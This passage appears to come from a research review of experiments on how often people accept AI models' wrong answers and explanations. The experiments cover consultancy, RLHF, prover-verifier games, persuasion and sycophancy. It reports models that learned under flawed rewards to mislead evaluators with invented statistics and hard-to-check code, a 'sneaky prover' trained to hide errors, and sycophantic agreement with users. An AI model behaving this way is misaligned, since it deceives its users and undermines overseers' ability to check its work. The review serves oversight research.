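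A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label with an explanation lowered belief more than the label alone did. This is good evidence that people accept more errors when a wrong answer comes with an explanation. It also suggests that the label had more than twice the effect of the explanation, at least for false headlines.

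Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but this result is doubtful. They measured persuasiveness by how far people moved their ratings in either direction, which leaves honest explanations less room to have an effect when people start out closer to the truth. For example, someone who first rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but down by 3 after a deceptive one.

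The researchers separately tested whether people notice bad logic. They called an explanation logically valid if it would, if true, establish the label, and invalid if it only appeared to. In one invalid explanation, the AI supported a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza" by stating that the organisation was planning a bus tour for a different campaign. Even if the tour were real, it wouldn't make the headline true.

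Invalid explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines (a coefficient of −0.35, p = 0.02), but not significantly less effective at making people doubt true ones. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching logic could help people resist deception. That might help with the disease test, but a deceptive explanation can also be logical but rest on an invented fact. Anyone who accepts the monastery records has some reason to think that Luther was a first name, and only checking the records would reveal the problem.

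People who did well on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. The researchers didn't measure actual knowledge, so this result may not hold for people who are well informed.

The earlier version also had about 600 people judge trivia, but one of its printed examples has its labels reversed. It labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are in fact orange. The error may be only in the printed example. The later paper reports only the headline experiment.

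### Arguing against the model's own view

In both experiments, the models often argued for answers they would not have given themselves. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a model less convincing. They first measured what four models "believed" about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, counting an answer as a belief if the model kept to it when they repeated and reworded the question. This left 145 questions. Each model then acted as a consultant for both sides, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the arguments.

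Consultants and debaters won more often when they defended the side they believed in. This suggests that experiments with assigned wrong answers underestimate how persuasive natural errors are, since a model that has made a mistake is usually defending an answer it judges to be correct.

But the judge may have shared the consultants' views. For a given question, it chose the same side in 78% of consultancy sessions on average, although the consultants argued for each side equally often. A judge that always followed the consultant would have chosen each side half the time. If models tend to agree about moral questions, a consultant arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the judge's.

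A second test suggests the opposite. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model and rated those against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. People might react to both kinds of argument differently than GPT-5 did. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show how often anyone would accept a wrong one.

### How assigned errors differ from natural ones

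Assigned wrong answers differ from natural errors in at least four ways, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction:

| | Assigned wrong answers | Natural errors | Likely bias in estimates from assigned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | Any, including easy ones | Mostly hard ones | Acceptance too low, lost accuracy too high |
| **Knowledge** | Model often has the right answer | Model usually takes its answer to be right | Unclear |
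| **Confidence** | High, because the model has to win | May show some doubt | Acceptance too high |
| **Frequency** | Often half of all answers | Usually fewer | Acceptance too low |

An experimenter can assign a model a wrong answer that few people will believe, such as that Neil Armstrong wasn't the first person on the moon. But the errors a model makes on its own fall mostly on questions that people also find hard, as Xu and colleagues' data showed.

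People working alone on the quiz got 12 of the 54 questions right more than 90% of the time. Without those 12 easy questions, acceptance of Claude's wrong answers rises from 46% to 50%, but the accuracy lost to deception shrinks from 15.1 percentage points to 10.9. The loss is smaller because people would have given more of those wrong answers to the harder questions even without Claude.

A model that can answer a question correctly can leave out facts that point to the right answer when it argues for a wrong one. A model that is mistaken might include such a fact by accident, as GPT-3.5 did with the claim about Charles Evans Hughes. This would make assigned errors harder to catch than the model's own mistakes.

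However, developers train models to be truthful, which can make them worse at defending wrong answers. In experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, models sometimes undermined the wrong answers they were supposed to defend. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues required consultants to stick to a consistent line of argument, partly because truthful training might otherwise pull both sides of a debate towards the same position. Models were also found to argue better for what they believe, and both effects would make assigned errors easier to catch. The net effect probably depends on the model and its instructions.

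An ordinary assistant can express uncertainty, which gives people a reason to check its answer. In Bansal and colleagues' review experiments, low confidence pointed to most of the AI's errors. Instructing a model to persuade suppresses this signal. The quiz instructions told Claude never to include disclaimers, and both models hedged less than the human persuaders did. The resulting bias will be smaller for assistants that sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong.

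People become suspicious of an adviser that is wrong half the time. In the quiz, acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. This implies a drop from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth, even though nobody learned the correct answers until the end. Acceptance of its right answers didn't fall significantly. When Claude argued for a wrong answer and people remained at least 80% confident in the right one, they also followed its later advice less often.

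An assistant that is usually right gives people fewer such warnings. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiment were much more likely to accept a model's wrong argument when feedback had shown them that its earlier answers were right. The 45% false acceptance rate in the quiz could therefore underestimate how often people accept wrong answers from an assistant they have learned to trust.

Consultancy is a worst case in only some respects. The consultant is wrong half the time and argues as persuasively as it can. But frequent errors also make judges more wary, and some questions may be easy enough that judges can reject the wrong answer. The false acceptance rate in such an experiment is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often people accept a model's ordinary mistakes.

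### Testing both kinds of error on the same questions

A direct comparison would start with a model answering several hundred two-option questions as well as it can. Researchers would take the questions it got wrong and randomly assign evaluators to one of four groups:

- **No AI.** Evaluators see only the question and the two options.
- **Answer alone.** They also see the model's wrong answer.
- **Natural explanation.** They see the wrong answer with the explanation the model gave while trying to be right.
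- **Assigned explanation.** They see the same wrong answer with an explanation the model wrote after the researchers had revealed the right answer and told it to defend the wrong one.

In the last three groups, the researchers would include enough right answers that the model was wrong, say, 20% of the time. The two explanation groups would then have the same question, answer and error rate, so any difference between them would come from what the model knew and how it argued. Rewriting both explanations to sound equally confident would show how much of that difference came from tone. Two more groups could test the remaining differences. One would see assigned wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and the other would see a model that was wrong half the time.

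If evaluators accept about half of the wrong answers, each explanation group needs roughly 400 judgments of wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference. If each person judges 20 answers, four of them wrong, each group needs at least 100 people, and more if some people accept answers much more readily than others.

The closest existing experiment used models as judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran ordinary and open consultancy on the same nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the consultant. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. A model's own errors can therefore persuade a weaker model as well as its correct answers do, even when it hasn't been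 told to defend a wrong answer.

This result compares the consultant's right choices with its wrong ones, which are necessarily on different questions, so it doesn't show whether a chosen error is more convincing than an assigned one. The consultant's task was also still to persuade the judge, whereas an ordinary assistant's task is to answer the question. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tests open consultancy with human judges, but every participant gets a consultant that chooses its own answer, so it doesn't compare chosen and assigned errors either.

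## Training and scaling experiments on whether better models mislead more

In the quiz experiment, people accepted about 45% of the wrong answers that Claude defended. The experiment tested only one model at one time. Newer models might be more convincing when they are wrong, but they are also wrong less often. Whether people accept more errors overall depends on which change is larger.

### Errors, acceptance and accepted errors

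As models improve, their error rate and evaluators' false acceptance rate can move in different directions. Multiplying the two gives the accepted-error rate, the share of all answers that are wrong and get accepted anyway:

accepted-error rate = error rate × false acceptance rate

Suppose evaluators judge an old model's answers to 1,000 questions and a new model's answers to the same questions.

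| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers** | 300 | 150 |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 120 | 105 |
| **Error rate** | 30% | 15% |
| **False acceptance rate** | 40% | 70% |
| **Accepted-error rate** | 12% | 10.5% |

Accepted errors fall slightly here, and would rise only if evaluators accepted more than 80% of the new model's errors (12 / 15). If the new model's error rate were below 12%, accepted errors would fall even if evaluators accepted every error. But these are rates per answer, so if people asked the new model twice as many questions, they would accept 210 errors instead of 120.

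The false acceptance rate can rise without errors becoming more convincing. Suppose half of the old model's 300 errors were obvious and half were subtle, and evaluators accepted 15 of the obvious ones (10%) and 105 of the subtle ones (70%). If the new model eliminates the obvious errors and repeats the subtle ones word for word, the false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 70%. Evaluators may also become less careful once a model has a good record, as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment did. To find out whether the errors themselves have become more convincing, researchers have to compare wrong answers to the same questions from models that the evaluators can't tell apart.

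### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and collaborators measured how often people accepted a small model's errors before and after RLHF, which trains a model on human approval. The evaluators were not told which version they were judging.

In the first task, the model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses.

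In the second task, the model wrote Python programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests on it. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. In training, however, the model only had to pass the two easiest to earn its reward. The researchers chose this rule to imitate human evaluators, who had written two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

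| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in approval** | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| **Evaluators' judgments that were wrong** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **False acceptance rate** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's true accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward. The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the increase.

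The change in the accepted-error rate follows from these figures, because accepted errors count both as approvals and as wrong judgments:

accepted-error rate = ½ × (approval rate + share of wrong judgments − accuracy)

With the general reward, the accepted-error rate rose by ½ × (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) = 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so almost all the extra approvals went to wrong answers. If accuracy did not change in the other two cases, the rate rose by about 11 points with the specific reward and 14 points in programming.

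The evaluators used the full three minutes per question with both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless. The model's errors had changed. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. It supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, which made it harder to find mistakes by reading the code.

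The researchers also trained versions of the model on true correctness instead of imitated human judgment. Accuracy rose, and the false acceptance rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that the model could rarely have learned to answer the questions correctly. The code cut off each passage after a few hundred words, and GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original training, the model learned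 to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

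According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend these limits as realistic because human evaluators often lack the time or information to check an answer. This is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward model, but it is less convincing for the model in training, because developers would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. A model that can't find the right answer can earn more approval only by becoming more persuasive.

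The critics didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, so the original finding that people accepted a larger share of the trained model's errors still stands. But it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Even if it does, people might not accept more wrong answers overall. In the corrected training, the error rate fell from 51% to 28%. If the false acceptance rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from about 24% to 20%.

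Some other evidence suggests that training on approval encourages misleading text. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating after RLHF, an increase of 48%. On a test of political neutrality, the model also used more vague wording and empty rhetoric. It paltered somewhat more too, misleading people with true statements as the explanation in the disease test does. These results measure misleading language, but not whether people believe it.

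### Training for answers that people can check

Training only for correctness can cause a different problem by making a model's solutions hard to understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a GPT-4-family model only for correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its written solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

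Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones before the model's training, but became slower and less accurate as the training went on. The decline was largest on problems that the model often got wrong, which are the ones evaluators most need to be able to check.

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues developed a training method with three roles:

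- **Verifier.** A much smaller model learns to predict whether a solution is right.
- **Helpful prover.** The large model earns reward for solutions that are right and that convince the verifier.
- **Sneaky prover.** The same large model, with different instructions, earns reward for solutions that are wrong and that convince the verifier.

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds, so it learned to catch the sneaky prover's tricks. The helpful prover then had to write solutions that a stricter verifier would accept. The small verifier stood in for a person less capable than the model.

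Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The helpful prover therefore makes twice as many errors, and evaluators would have to be half as likely to accept each one to keep the rate of accepted errors the same. The main results combine the contractors' accuracy on right and wrong solutions, so they don't show whether contractors became that much better at rejecting errors.

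The sneaky prover became better at fooling both the verifier and people. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one had a single flaw, an equation that didn't match the problem's wording. The contractors' accuracy in judging its solutions fell over the rounds, although the researchers warn that this was a pilot study with design flaws. A method that teaches a model to write checkable solutions can also produce a model that hides errors well, depending on the role it is given.

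The method also depended on the gap between the two models. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the large model's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to read. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed this. If not, the method may fail when a model is far more capable than whoever checks it.

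Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained with their version of the earlier method was right only 22.3% of the time. These were small, older models, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. When the solver is wrong, the second model also has to make the wrong answer as convincing as it can, so the method relies on the verifier to reject it.

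### Model size and political persuasion

Researchers have compared many more models in experiments on political persuasion. These experiments measure how far a conversation moves someone's support for a policy, for example from 40 to 50 on a 100-point scale. Such questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiments can show whether more capable models are more persuasive, but not how often people accept factual errors.

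Model size seems to have little effect on how persuasive short written messages are. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come simply from writing coherently and staying on topic.

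Conversations gave larger models more of an advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models that were trying to change their minds. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised its effect on attitudes by about 1.6 points. But among models that companies had fine-tuned in their own ways, the largest wasn't the most persuasive:

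| Model | Estimated training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Shift in attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, August 2024** | 1 | 8.6 points |
| **GPT-4o, March 2025** | 1 | 11.8 points |
| **GPT-4.5** | 5.5 | 10.5 points |
| **Grok 3** | 12 | 9.1 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differed only in their post-training, the training a model gets after learning to predict text. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain from size alone.

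The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 points on average and made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

More persuasive models tended to make less accurate claims. The newer GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Another model told to use made-up information made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they made many claims, and models that made more claims also got more wrong.

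This trade-off may be weaker in newer models. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of its claims were accurate. This result is for only one model.

### AI against expert persuaders

The human persuaders in the quiz experiment wrote little and seem to have prepared little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose their issues and were paid to research the arguments. The debaters shifted attitudes by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models also did better than professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament.

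The models' advantage came largely from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. In these conversations, the models used fewer words like "absolutely" than the human persuaders did, so confident wording didn't explain their advantage, although it had seemed to in the quiz.

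Anyone would find it hard to check so many claims. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with the source article in front of them took twice that long to check one detail.

Another result from the experiment comes closer to measuring acceptance of factual errors. Participants later rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and their ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes in attitude as accurate ones. People don't seem to have noticed much of the false information, but the researchers didn't ask whether they believed each claim, and someone might reject a claim without concluding that their partner had lied.

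The models shifted attitudes by about 14 points on average, compared with 11.8 points for the more persuasive GPT-4o a year earlier. This is weak evidence that newer models are more persuasive, because the issues, instructions and comparison groups differed, and GPT-4o was also one of the models in the later experiments. Most of the effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later.

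### What nobody has measured

No study seems to have tested how often people accept wrong explanations from successive generations of current models on the same questions. The RLHF experiment used the same questions throughout but compared one small model before and after training. The persuasion experiments cover many models but measure attitudes rather than whether people accept wrong explanations.

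The closest study is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which compared several families of models on tasks of varying difficulty. Tasks that were easy for people were generally easy for the models too, but even larger and more heavily trained models weren't fully reliable on them. In an AlphaGalileo press release, Schellaert concludes that people rely too much on models and can't be counted on to recognise the models' errors on easy or hard tasks. The results date from September 2024 and may not hold for current models, which make fewer and probably different errors.

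The comparison also gets harder to run as models improve. Suppose an old model gets 30% of questions wrong, and a new one gets 5% wrong, all of which the old model also missed. Researchers would need 2,000 questions to find 100 that both models got wrong. Those would be among the hardest questions, so the false acceptance rates would apply only to questions of that kind. To estimate accepted errors in ordinary use, the researchers would also have to measure how often people accept each model's answers to a random sample of all 2,000.

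## Experiments on agreement with the evaluator's prior beliefs

Whether people accept a wrong answer depends on their prior beliefs as well as on the model that gives it. Psychologists studied the effect of these beliefs long before AI advice existed, and researchers still argue over the two best-known experiments.

### Invalid arguments with believable conclusions

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Students read short arguments and decided whether each conclusion followed, assuming the information given was true. One argument was that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true in real life, but it doesn't follow from the premises. They show only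 that some cigarettes aren't addictive, so every addictive thing could still be a cigarette.

| Conclusions accepted | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (24 people)** | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| **Experiment 2 (64 people)** | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| **Experiment 3 (32 people)** | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The instructions in the third experiment put more stress on logical necessity, but students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

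One explanation Evans and colleagues consider is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Students' accounts of their reasoning give this some support. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it.

If people check less when they agree, they should be worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions are believable. The acceptance rates seem to show this, as does d', a measure of discrimination, which in the second experiment is about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. But these are rough estimates from group averages, and larger datasets don't show the same difference. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* pooled 22 studies with 993 people and found that believability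 doesn't generally affect how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. People accept more of both when the conclusion is believable. The analysis did find signs that the effect of believability varies with reasoning ability.

### Studies that support or oppose a view

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper tested whether people judge evidence by its result. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes and repeats their experiment. The original experiment had 48 Stanford students with strong views on the death penalty, half of them in favour. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each. The students then rated how well the researchers had done each study, on a scale from −8 to 8.

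| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study finding deterrence** | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| **Study finding none** | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Both sides preferred the study that agreed with them, a pattern called biased assimilation. The replication, which had 118 participants, found the same pattern. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, suggest how it happens. Their participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

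Lord and his co-authors also concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, but this claim has held up less well. After reading both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against. But everyone read the same mixture, so the experiment had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw on each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. They add that no replication has found polarisation when it measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that true polarisation occurs, but rarely.

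People can call a study weak and still learn from it. An explanation may likewise sway an evaluator who criticises it, so experiments need to record the evaluator's final decision as well as their rating of the explanation.

### When favouring agreement is rational

Suppose someone is 80% sure that A is the right answer to a two-option question, and that they are right 80% of the time when they feel this sure. They consult an unfamiliar AI. Half of such systems answer correctly 90% of the time and the other half guess at random, so on average they are right 70% of the time. The AI's mistakes are unrelated to the person's.

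If the AI also picks A, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is right | AI picks A) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90

If it picks B,

P(A is right | AI picks B) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The person should also change their opinion of the AI. A good system would agree with them 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and one that guesses would agree 50% of the time. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the system is good from 50% to 60%, and disagreement lowers it to 34%.

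So a perfectly rational person would trust the AI more when it agreed with them but stick with A either way, accepting all of the matching advice and none of the conflicting advice. The same reasoning partly justifies the response of the students who read about the death penalty, because a study that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to be flawed. It doesn't justify belief bias, because students in the belief-bias experiments had to judge only whether a conclusion followed from premises they were told to assume.

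To show bias, a study needs to find more than a preference for agreement. It could show that people were overconfident in their first belief, for example because they were right only 60% of the time when they felt 80% sure. It could also show that conflicting advice changes their confidence too little. In the example, disagreement should cut confidence from 80% to 63%. Someone who first rates the AI as less accurate because it disagreed, and then gives its answer less weight for that reason, counts the disagreement twice and ends up at about 70%. A third sign would be that people's ratings of an AI still depend on whether it agrees with them after they have learned exactly how accurate it is.

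### AI advice that matches a first judgment

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with recommendations from a mock AI. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when they matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgment. These responses could all be sensible by the standard of the Bayesian example.

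Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for bias in cases where the first judgment was wrong. They had 28 pathology experts estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI's estimate. The researchers then modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

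| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI within 15 points of first estimate** | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| **AI further away** | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Experts seem to have given the AI more weight when its advice was close to their own mistake. But the analysis may exaggerate this difference because it includes only cases in which the final estimate was wrong. When distant advice was right, an expert who followed it closely would usually have ended up right too, so the analysis leaves out cases in which distant advice had a strong influence. On a simpler measure of how far experts moved towards the AI in the same cases, the gap was small (0.55 against 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1).

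A larger dataset comes from an experiment by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Doctors judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone, and in later sessions with an AI's answer or with an explained answer. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, sorted the 109 doctors' decisions with explained advice by whether the doctor and the AI had initially agreed:

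| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | AI right | AI wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First diagnosis also matched** | 795 of 853 (93%) | 131 of 150 (87%) | 0.35 | −1.32 |
| **First diagnosis differed** | 199 of 359 (55%) | 64 of 146 (44%) | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the pooled counts. Doctors were far more likely to end up with the AI's answer if it matched their initial answer, but they were about equally poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones either way. Prior agreement, much like believability in the pooled studies of logical arguments, was associated with a large difference in acceptance bias and almost none in discrimination.

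The doctors had already made the same 131 errors alone, so the AI didn't cause all of them. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where the doctor and the AI are wrong together. In an experiment with 11 physicians diagnosing ear infections in children, false confirmations made up more than two-thirds of all errors. That share includes many errors that would have remained without any advice.

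*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how often physicians can reach an AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who couldn't see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), compared with 29 of 51 (57%) for physicians who could. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the matching errors among physicians who saw the suggestion would probably have happened without it.

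When an AI repeats a doctor's error, the doctor can miss a chance to notice the mistake because no disagreement prompts a second look. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists and found more fixations on the screen, a sign of greater mental effort, when they disagreed with the AI.

### Preference for agreeable wrong answers

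In these experiments the AI didn't know what the person thought. A chatbot often does, because the user has told it, and it may adjust its answer to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues compared responses that convincingly endorsed a user's mistaken belief with responses that corrected it. Both human evaluators and preference models (reward models trained on such judgments) chose the agreeable wrong response over the correct one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". The evaluators may not have shared the user's mistaken belief, so convincing writing may explain the result as much as agreement does.

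The team also used the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to choose the best of several candidate responses. The chosen responses were more sycophantic than those chosen by a version of the model designed to avoid sycophancy. The Claude 2 model had learned from AI judgments as well as human ones, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to human preferences alone.

Later work supports a weaker claim about human preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preference judgments, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The evidence is stronger for personal advice. The same paper cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which users could prefer and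 trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), users have also rated sycophantic models as less biased.

Sycophancy makes agreement weaker evidence. Suppose the AI in the Bayesian example repeats the user's stated view half the time and otherwise answers as before. Its agreement should then raise the user's confidence from 80% to only 84%, instead of 90%. Its disagreement should still lower confidence to 63%, because the AI never disagrees when it is just repeating the user's view. Someone who has told a chatbot what they think should therefore pay more attention to its objections than to its support.

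### Whether agreement amplifies the effect of an explanation

A wrong answer can be convincing because it matches what someone already thinks or because of its explanation. Some observations suggest that these effects don't simply add up, and that an explanation is more persuasive when it supports a view the person already holds. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Wysocki and others in which people deciding whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19 used an AI's explanations to justify their first decisions, but didn't change their minds when the explanations contradicted those decisions. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* similarly reports that radiologists used explanations close to their own way of thinking.

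To test for amplification, researchers need wrong answers that match or conflict with a first judgment, each with and without an explanation. In a regression, with match and explanation each coded 1 or 0:

z(false acceptance rate) = a + b × match + e × explanation + i × match × explanation

Here b is the effect of agreement alone, e is the effect of the explanation when the answer conflicts with the evaluator's prior beliefs, and i is the interaction. If i is zero, the two effects add, and if it is positive, agreement increases the effect of the explanation.

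The scale matters, as it did for belief bias. In this invented example, the explanation has the same effect in both rows on the z scale, but looks weaker for matching answers in percentage points:

| Wrong answers accepted | Answer alone | With explanation | Change in points | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conflicts with first judgment** | 30% | 49% | +19 | +0.5 |
| **Matches first judgment** | 80% | 91% | +11 | +0.5 |

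If agreement doubled the explanation's effect, the 91% would become about 97%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a study would need roughly 350 independent judgments of wrong answers in each of the four cells.

Two-option questions don't allow a fair comparison between wrong advice that matches a person's first answer and wrong advice that conflicts with it, because everyone in the first group was already wrong and everyone in the second was right. With four options, researchers could take people whose first answer was wrong and randomly show each of them either that answer or a different wrong one. For example, someone who answered 95% on the disease test might see either 95% or 5%. Another group should answer twice without advice, to show how many people would keep their first answer anyway.

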